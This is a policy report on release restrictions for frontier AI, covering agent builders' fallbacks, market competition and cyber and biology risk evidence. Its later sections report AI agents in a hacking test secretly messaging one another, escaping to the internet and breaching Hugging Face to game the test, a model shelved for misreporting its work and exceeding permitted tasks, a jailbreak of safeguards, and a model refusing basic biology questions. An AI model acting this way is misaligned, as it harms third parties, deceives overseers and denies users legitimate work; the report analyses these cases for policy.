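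In the earlier example, a builder that finished 1,000 claims a day without error-checking would have paid nearly $20,000 extra over the 18 days of the June shutdown by using the cheaper but less reliable model. That is roughly what a better fallback would have saved. It might pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time, so preparing a near-perfect substitute for a rare event could cost more than it saves. Having no substitute would be much worse, because the product would stop. For a company as small as Avallon, one adequate fallback is a sensible place to begin, and it would also help during ordinary outages.

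A downloaded open-weight model also makes a good reserve. The best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index this year, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For some work the loss may be smaller. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of Dan and colleagues' coding tasks, compared with 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra, with each model running in its developer's own scaffold. All three may have seen some of the public code in training, so these scores could overstate their ability. A builder that keeps a model in reserve would also have to pay for hardware that sits idle most of the time. It could instead store the weights and arrange to rent computers when needed, but it should test that arrangement before an emergency.

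Contracts can cover some of the risks that engineering can't remove. A model developer can't promise to defy a government order, but it could promise to tell customers promptly, refund prepaid use and keep an older version available where the law allows. In its contracts with its own customers, a builder can avoid naming a single model, reserve the right to use a tested substitute, and extend its deadlines if a government order interrupts the service. A customer such as an insurer may reasonably want to approve the substitute. If it does so when it signs the contract, after reviewing the test results, the builder can switch models the same day the original becomes unavailable.

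## Which agent builders gain and which lose

A delay in releasing a model changes competition among agent builders when a few companies get the model early, or when the developer holding it back also sells its own agent. Fenwick points out that a delay shared by every builder doesn't change who is ahead.

### Large firms, start-ups and builders abroad

A company on a trusted-partner list gets to use a new model before companies that aren't on it. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, the head start was 13 days, which is too short to rebuild most products. Access to Mythos is a bigger advantage, because Anthropic has limited it to selected organisations since April. A security company with Mythos can spend those months learning what the model does well, and can offer customers a tool that its competitors can't buy.

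Fenwick advises companies to seek a place in a developer's early-access programme. DXC, which has 1,100 insurance customers, can probably get a developer's attention more easily than Avallon, which has seven staff. Tunguz's *The Great Segmentation* describes a market dividing into closed camps, and gives the example of Salesforce making Claude the default model in its customer-management software. Tunguz is a venture investor, so he has a stake in how the market develops.

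Most start-ups depend on the same few suppliers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine out of ten companies in Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI, and that nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Start-ups left off a list are therefore still on equal terms with one another, and fall behind mainly when they compete with a large firm that is on it.

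A builder abroad can be denied a newer model however large or careful it is. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, treats the June order and the executive order as signs that governments increasingly see frontier AI as a security matter. A Berlin company could lose a German insurer's business to an American rival that has the newer model. It might make up some of that loss with customers who were alarmed by the Fable shutdown and want an agent that runs on a downloaded model.

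### When ordinary work looks dangerous

A company that tests hospital networks for weaknesses asks a model for much the same help as a criminal would. According to ORF Middle East, OpenAI put stricter automated safeguards on GPT-5.5 while expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. A vetted security company can therefore do work that the safeguards would block for an unvetted competitor. A new firm may lack the clients and track record that established firms can show during vetting.

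Biology companies have a similar problem, and a scheme for vetting cybersecurity firms doesn't help them. If Fable refuses basic biology questions, as some users complained in July, a company building a drug-research agent has to send those questions to another model. It might choose an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so strict safeguards on one model can push legitimate customers towards a model with hardly any.

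### Developers that compete with their customers

Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies that build coding agents and also sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI also sells these companies access to its models and has its own coding agent, Codex. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business market for models at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

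Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings argues that Anthropic could apply this to coding, legal or financial agents. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a reasonable commercial explanation, but Windsurf also competed with Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, warns that a supplier could also quietly slow a competitor's service, which would be harder to detect than cutting it off.

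A restriction on releasing a model adds to the developer's advantage over rival agent builders if the developer can still use the model internally. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model on March 1 and a government review delays its release until April 30. The Codex team can spend those 60 days adapting its agent to the model and launch the new version on April 30. A rival that first gets access that day and needs six weeks for the same work will be ready around June 11. OpenAI would have had some head start without the review, but the review makes it 60 days longer. OpenAI's researchers could also use the withheld model to help build the next one.

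There is some evidence that a developer could use a withheld model to take business from its customers. During the GPT-5.6 preview, some of OpenAI's partners used the model through Codex, while a competing coding agent couldn't offer it unless its maker was on the list. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, five days before Fable returned to the public. OpenAI was also running an unreleased prototype when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. None of these cases shows a developer doing this, but it would be hard to see from outside, because customers would notice only that the developer's own agent had improved.

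Several proposals cover developers' internal use of their models, but mainly for safety. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict it. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft covers a model's "release or use", which could include the developer's own use. New York's amended RAISE Act requires only regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The approval requirements in the MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act apply to release, so a developer could apparently keep using its model while waiting for approval.

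Even the SAFE AI Act wouldn't remove the head start, because a model could pass the internal test months before its release. Congress could ban developers from using a model in their commercial work until customers had it. But developers would still need to run the model to find and fix its faults, and inspectors would find it very hard to distinguish testing a coding agent from improving it for sale.

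Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a rule against unfair discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. It would stop a developer from cutting off a customer for competing with it, or from copying a customer's product using that customer's data. Brookings supports a similar rule but doubts that Congress will pass one soon, and says existing antitrust law is unlikely to help. The rule might apply if OpenAI put a new model into Codex before offering it to others, but it would be harder to apply if only OpenAI's staff used the model.

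### How Cursor nearly lost OpenAI's models

A private supplier can cut off a builder without any government order, as OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor shows. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's contract, with a proposed cutoff date of November 12.

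OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it was withdrawing its models from Cursor because it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk had also admitted in court that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it wouldn't supply Cursor with future models, including Astra.

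Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Competition between suppliers protected Cursor, as Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor even though it had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor in January.

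The market research firm IDC (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI was using access to its models against competitors, and that the withdrawal strengthened Codex. OpenAI's stated worry about its terms may also have been sincere.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned November 12 cutoff, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

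Cursor had 76 days' notice, far more than builders got when Fable went offline. Cursor's users could also get around the cutoff, because OpenAI was still selling the same models to everyone else. When an order withdraws a model completely, users have no other way to reach it. But a builder the size of Avallon couldn't expect a supplier to negotiate with it for three months, whether it lost access because of a government or a competitor.

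### Builders that use open-weight models

Builders using open-weight models gain when closed models become scarce or unreliable. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, estimated an "80% chance" that a start-up seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open model, according to Brookings. These start-ups may still depend heavily on the three American suppliers, since one company can use several models.

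Builders that rely on Chinese models also face risks. Cursor, which built its own model on top of a Moonshot model, told House investigators that it would look into phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The investigators recommended banning these models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.

Some developers also attach commercial conditions to their models. Tunguz writes that Z.ai released a smaller version of GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence but requires a review for companies with revenue above $10 billion that want to host the main model. This wouldn't affect a start-up running its own copy, but it could leave start-ups with fewer large companies to rent the model from.

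### Exempt builders still pay some of the costs

The FRONTIER Act's duties depend on a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have independent auditors check every year that they followed it. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations. A developer would be in this top category if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, counting affiliated companies, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in Amuse on X, a commentator's newsletter.

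Avallon is far below these thresholds, but it has to rent a model from another company. If it chooses one of the three market leaders, its supplier will probably be in the top category. The newsletter warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could have the same effect as a ban. If a developer held back its model for nine months while waiting for an assessor, Avallon would have to wait too. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to check each year whether there are enough assessors.

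The direct cost of complying would add little to what each customer pays. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spent $10 million on audits and reports, it could recover the full amount by raising prices 2%, which would take the cost of an agent run from $2.00 to $2.04. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same spending would add a tenth of a cent to that run.

Ordinary commercial decisions can raise prices much more. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 mini on December 11, after six months' notice, and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as its replacement. At the prices in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the cost of a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would rise from 0.45 cents to 1.5 cents. A builder could pay 0.15 cents by choosing GPT-6 Luna instead, if Luna is good enough for the job.

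Identity checks and record-keeping could burden small builders more than large ones. If a developer has to know who is using its model, a builder may have to verify the identities of its customers' employees and record which person or agent sent each request. Suppose the software and staff time cost $50,000 a year. A start-up with ten customers would need $5,000 from each, while a company with 1,100 customers would need about $45. The real cost could be much higher or lower, but it wouldn't shrink in proportion to the number of customers.

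A builder can lose a sale over data retention. A model developer that has to investigate incidents may want to keep customers' prompts for weeks, but the builder may have promised an insurer that nobody will store its medical files. The builder then has to renegotiate that promise or use another model. Baker Botts advises companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers now, because the proposed rules are likely to shape future contracts. Fenwick expects voluntary federal standards to spread into government purchasing and regulated industries. A small builder could then have to follow these standards because its customers demand it, even if no law applies to it.

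### What builders could gain from controls

An insurer is more likely to trust a start-up's agent if someone independent has tested the model it runs on. Such testing would help Avallon more than DXC, which already has a long record with insurers. But a test of Claude wouldn't show whether Avallon's scaffold pays the right person, so the insurer would still have to test the finished agent.

Clearer liability rules could also help agent builders. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, the insurer, the agent builder and the model's developer may each blame the others. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule for developers could protect a builder that had not been careless. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act could expose such a builder to liability, because they also cover companies that operate agents.

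Builders would also benefit if reviews before release led to fewer sudden withdrawals. Fable suggests that reviews may not prevent many of them, if Anthropic is right that the government had approved its release. A review would reassure builders more if the law limited officials' grounds for withdrawing a model afterwards.

### What builders have asked for

In July nearly 200 start-ups and other companies, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked the White House not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). In their letter, they called a ban a "tax on intelligence" and argued that foreign competitors would keep using the models (IT之家, 2026, *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型*). The signatories want cheap models, and Y Combinator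 owns shares in many companies that use them. Their argument about foreign competitors is still a good one, because an American ban wouldn't apply to a builder in Singapore.

Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 companies in opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models. They also have commercial interests. For instance, Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

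ACT, a trade body for small app makers, makes a more modest request. *ACT Supports the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act* (2026) backs a bill to document the difficulties small AI companies have in getting money, computing power and staff, so that Congress understands them before it writes broader rules. ACT's 2026 policy priorities also ask for rules that scale with a company's size and for merger policy that lets start-ups sell themselves to larger companies. Such sales could add to concerns about concentration, since the buyer may be a developer that supplies the start-up's competitors.

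Smaller AI companies also objected when the leaders of the largest ones called for a slowdown in September. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of a few labs (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, said people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result.

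Frosst speaks for a company that trains its own models and wants to catch up with the leaders. A company that only builds agents may have less to fear from a freeze, because it can keep renting the leading models and every rival has to use the same ones. It would have more to fear afterwards if the freeze left it with fewer suppliers and one of them sold a competing agent, such as one for processing insurance claims.

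## Whether restricting release reduces the danger

Restricting a model's release can keep it away from people who would misuse it and give everyone else time to prepare. Neither benefit matters much unless the model lets people do serious harm that they couldn't do with the tools they already have. The public evidence that models do this is now fairly strong for hacking and weak for biological weapons.

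### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where they have to steal data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In later tests, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). By late July, four publicly available closed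 models had completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The simulation is easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, and AISI gives the model a way in and doesn't penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

In December AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has automated protection on its computers and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

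Zero Energy still had no security team watching it. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, had found that the model could threaten real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may differ because the testers meant different things by "hardened".

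A criminal needs to find only one company whose defences are weak enough to break through. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results are a good guide to what someone could do with stolen weights or an equally capable open model. They overstate what an ordinary customer could do with a hosted model, whose filters would block much of this work.

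### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps inexperienced people do laboratory work that could also be useful for making a biological weapon. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 153 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the rest access to only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

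Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete all three.

The trial could also have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success became less likely) to 2.62.

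The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial's result is a good reason not to treat a high score on a written biology test as proof that a model is dangerous. The models in the trial had no safety filters running, so keeping them off the market would have prevented little harm from people like these participants. But Hong and colleagues didn't test trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Developers have also released several generations of models since the trial. No comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to be public, so the bills that cover biological weapons have less evidence to support them than the ones that cover hacking.

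### What defenders did with early access

Holding back a model that is good at hacking helps defenders if they use the time to fix their software. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 and didn't release a comparable model to the public until Fable 5 on June 9, so the project's partners had about nine weeks to make fixes.

In a May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

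Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fixed flaws much more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure presumably leaves out unfixed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

The backlog has grown since then. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had fixed 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported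 nothing new.

These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms, and it doesn't hear about every fix. Many of the flaws may also be minor. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated for severity (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Garrity also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard showed 421. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

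Mozilla could fix flaws quickly because it controls its own code and employs people to work on it. Anthropic reports that other companies used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers had fixed fewer than a third as many by November, with help from all of Anthropic's models. Many defenders seem to lack people to check and install fixes, rather than a better model for finding flaws.

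A longer delay would therefore help most if someone also funded more maintainers. Anthropic has begun working with a foundation that supports maintainers, but none of the release restrictions described so far provides that funding. Defenders can also keep an advantage after a model goes on sale. In October, Anthropic expanded a program that gives approved security professionals its most capable models with fewer filters, and said Glasswing members would move into it.

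### A breach that began inside the developer

The clearest case this year of AI agents attacking an outside company was the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills and had given it weaker safeguards than its public products have.

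The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In May, during training, they began leaving messages for one another in a shared system, and later found a way onto the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity, but staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI closed some of the gaps in early July and resumed testing.

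By July 8 the agents were back online and sharing what they learned. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They were trying to pass OpenAI's hacking test. Most already had the correct answer, but they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept going.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20.

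GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. It copied some private test data into a public collection. OpenAI had put Sol on general sale on July 9, after the government tested it. Even if that review was sound, it could have made no difference to how OpenAI's staff used Sol, or a more dangerous model, inside the company.

Most measures that governments have adopted or proposed would have had little effect on the breach, even if all had been in force.

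| Measure | Would it have applied to OpenAI's test? |
|---|---|
| June executive order | No, it offers voluntary review before release |
| MONITOR Act and American AI Security Act | No, their approval or review comes before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because it exempts structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if officials had found an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly, through government evaluators inside the company |
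| EU AI Act | Lawyers disagree about whether it covers such tests |
| September accord | Yes, but its promises are voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably, if the model exceeded the computing threshold |

To use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary would have had to learn about the agents before July 11, when OpenAI's own leaders didn't understand what was happening. An internal team had seen some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people handling the July 5 security incident didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

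Government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed sooner, although they could have missed the same signs. A containment rule could require developers to stop a test when agents reach the internet without permission, instead of leaving that decision to whoever is on duty.

Delaying a release could add to this risk if the developer spent the extra weeks running the model internally with weak safeguards. A long government review should therefore come with rules for what the developer does with the model in the meantime.

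### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose the government stops a developer from releasing a hosted model that is unusually good at hacking. The restriction stops protecting people once criminals can get a similar model from somebody else. Three waiting times matter:

- D, how long the restriction lasts
- R, how long it takes a rival that isn't covered by the restriction to release a similar hosted model
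- O, how long it takes for a similar open-weight model to appear.

The safeguards on the hosted model matter too. A criminal who can't get past them wouldn't have gained much from the release, so withholding the model doesn't delay that person's attack. If p is the share of would-be attackers who can get past the safeguards, a rough estimate of the average time gained is:

p × the shortest of D, R and O

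For R, one month is a reasonable guess. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. For O, the table uses AISI's figure of four to seven months for how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. One direct comparison fits that range. In July, the open model Kimi K3 completed about as many steps of The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier.

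Nobody has measured p. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards within days, though people disagree about how much this unlocked. The table uses guesses of 25% and 75% for p to show how much the answer depends on it. The table also assumes that rival models have equally good safeguards, that people can easily remove the safeguards from open models, and that a restriction doesn't slow the developers of open models.

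| Restriction | Longest possible gain | Average gain if p is 25% | Average gain if p is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer must wait, but a rival releases a similar model after a month | 1 month | 0.25 months | 0.75 months |
| All leading developers must wait 60 days | 2 months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| All leading developers must wait until an open model catches up | 4–7 months | 1–1.8 months | 3–5.3 months |
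| A developer may host its model but not publish the weights | 4–7 months | 3–5.3 months | 1–1.8 months |

The last row differs because publishing the weights would give everyone the model without effective safeguards. Hosting the model while keeping its weights private delays the attackers who can't get past the hosted safeguards, so the gain is (1 − p) × O. Better safeguards make it less useful to withhold hosted access and more useful to keep the weights private.

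On these assumptions, an order against a single developer, like the one in June, delays the danger by at most a few weeks. A rule covering every leading developer delays it longer, but the rule would have to last much longer than 60 days to match those developers' lead over open models.

The average can hide differences between attackers. A skilled group working for a foreign government is more likely to get past the safeguards than a teenager and could do far more damage, so the restriction might delay the most dangerous attackers by nearly the full waiting time. But such a group might also steal the model or build its own, which would shorten the delay.

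Somebody may also publish a way round a hosted model's safeguards, which would raise p towards 100% until the developer fixed the problem. Officials could reasonably withdraw the model for those days or weeks, even if a permanent ban wouldn't achieve much.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a gap of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one sometime in 2027. He advises organisations to install security fixes within hours, keep tested backups, and take internet-facing systems offline if they can't monitor or repair them. These measures would help against an open model as well as a restricted one.

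A delay of the same length might help less in biology. A software company can send users a fix, but doctors can't make the whole population immune to a new virus in four months. The delay would still prevent any attack that would otherwise have happened during those months, and preventing even a few could justify a long wait if each might kill thousands of people. The evidence from Hong and colleagues is too old and too uncertain to show how likely such an attack is.

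### When a developer holds back its own model

On September 28, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes misreported what it had done and sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

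No official had ordered OpenAI to do this, and the government's classified hacking test did not cover the problems OpenAI found. A developer can act as soon as it sees a bad result, without having to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent. GPT-6.1 Astra might well have remained legal to release under the bills that would let officials stop a model.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, because an agent that misreports its work would have harmed OpenAI's customers first. A developer has less reason to hold back a model that serves its customers well but helps criminals attack other people.

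OpenAI gave up less with this decision than it would have by abandoning its most capable line of models. It had introduced GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and a spokesperson said more models were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI had rejected one version over its behaviour, but the hacking ability of its models kept improving. By December, AISI was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed.

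Outsiders also can't check how strict OpenAI's safety standard was. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report didn't name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, the public might never have known about those results.

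Developers' judgments about readiness have changed quickly before. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. It released Fable to the public 18 days later. Anthropic may have finished better safeguards in that time, but the company that judged them ready had also built them and earned money from the release.

In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. It released the model in September but limited its full hacking abilities to approved users. If the safeguards hold, most customers get a useful model and defenders get a more capable one, which seems better than withholding it from everyone.

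The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence for compulsion, because OpenAI had the warning on June 27 and could have stopped. It took serious steps, but only after its agents had attacked another company. It locked away the research model's weights and delayed some of its largest training runs, and in September it temporarily halted training of its top models on tasks involving outside tools.

A law could leave the first decision about release to developers and still make that decision easier to check. For example, it could require developers to give a regulator the safety test results for every frontier model, including those they use only internally. A regulator with the results for GPT-6.1 Astra could then ask another developer why it was releasing a model that had done just as badly.
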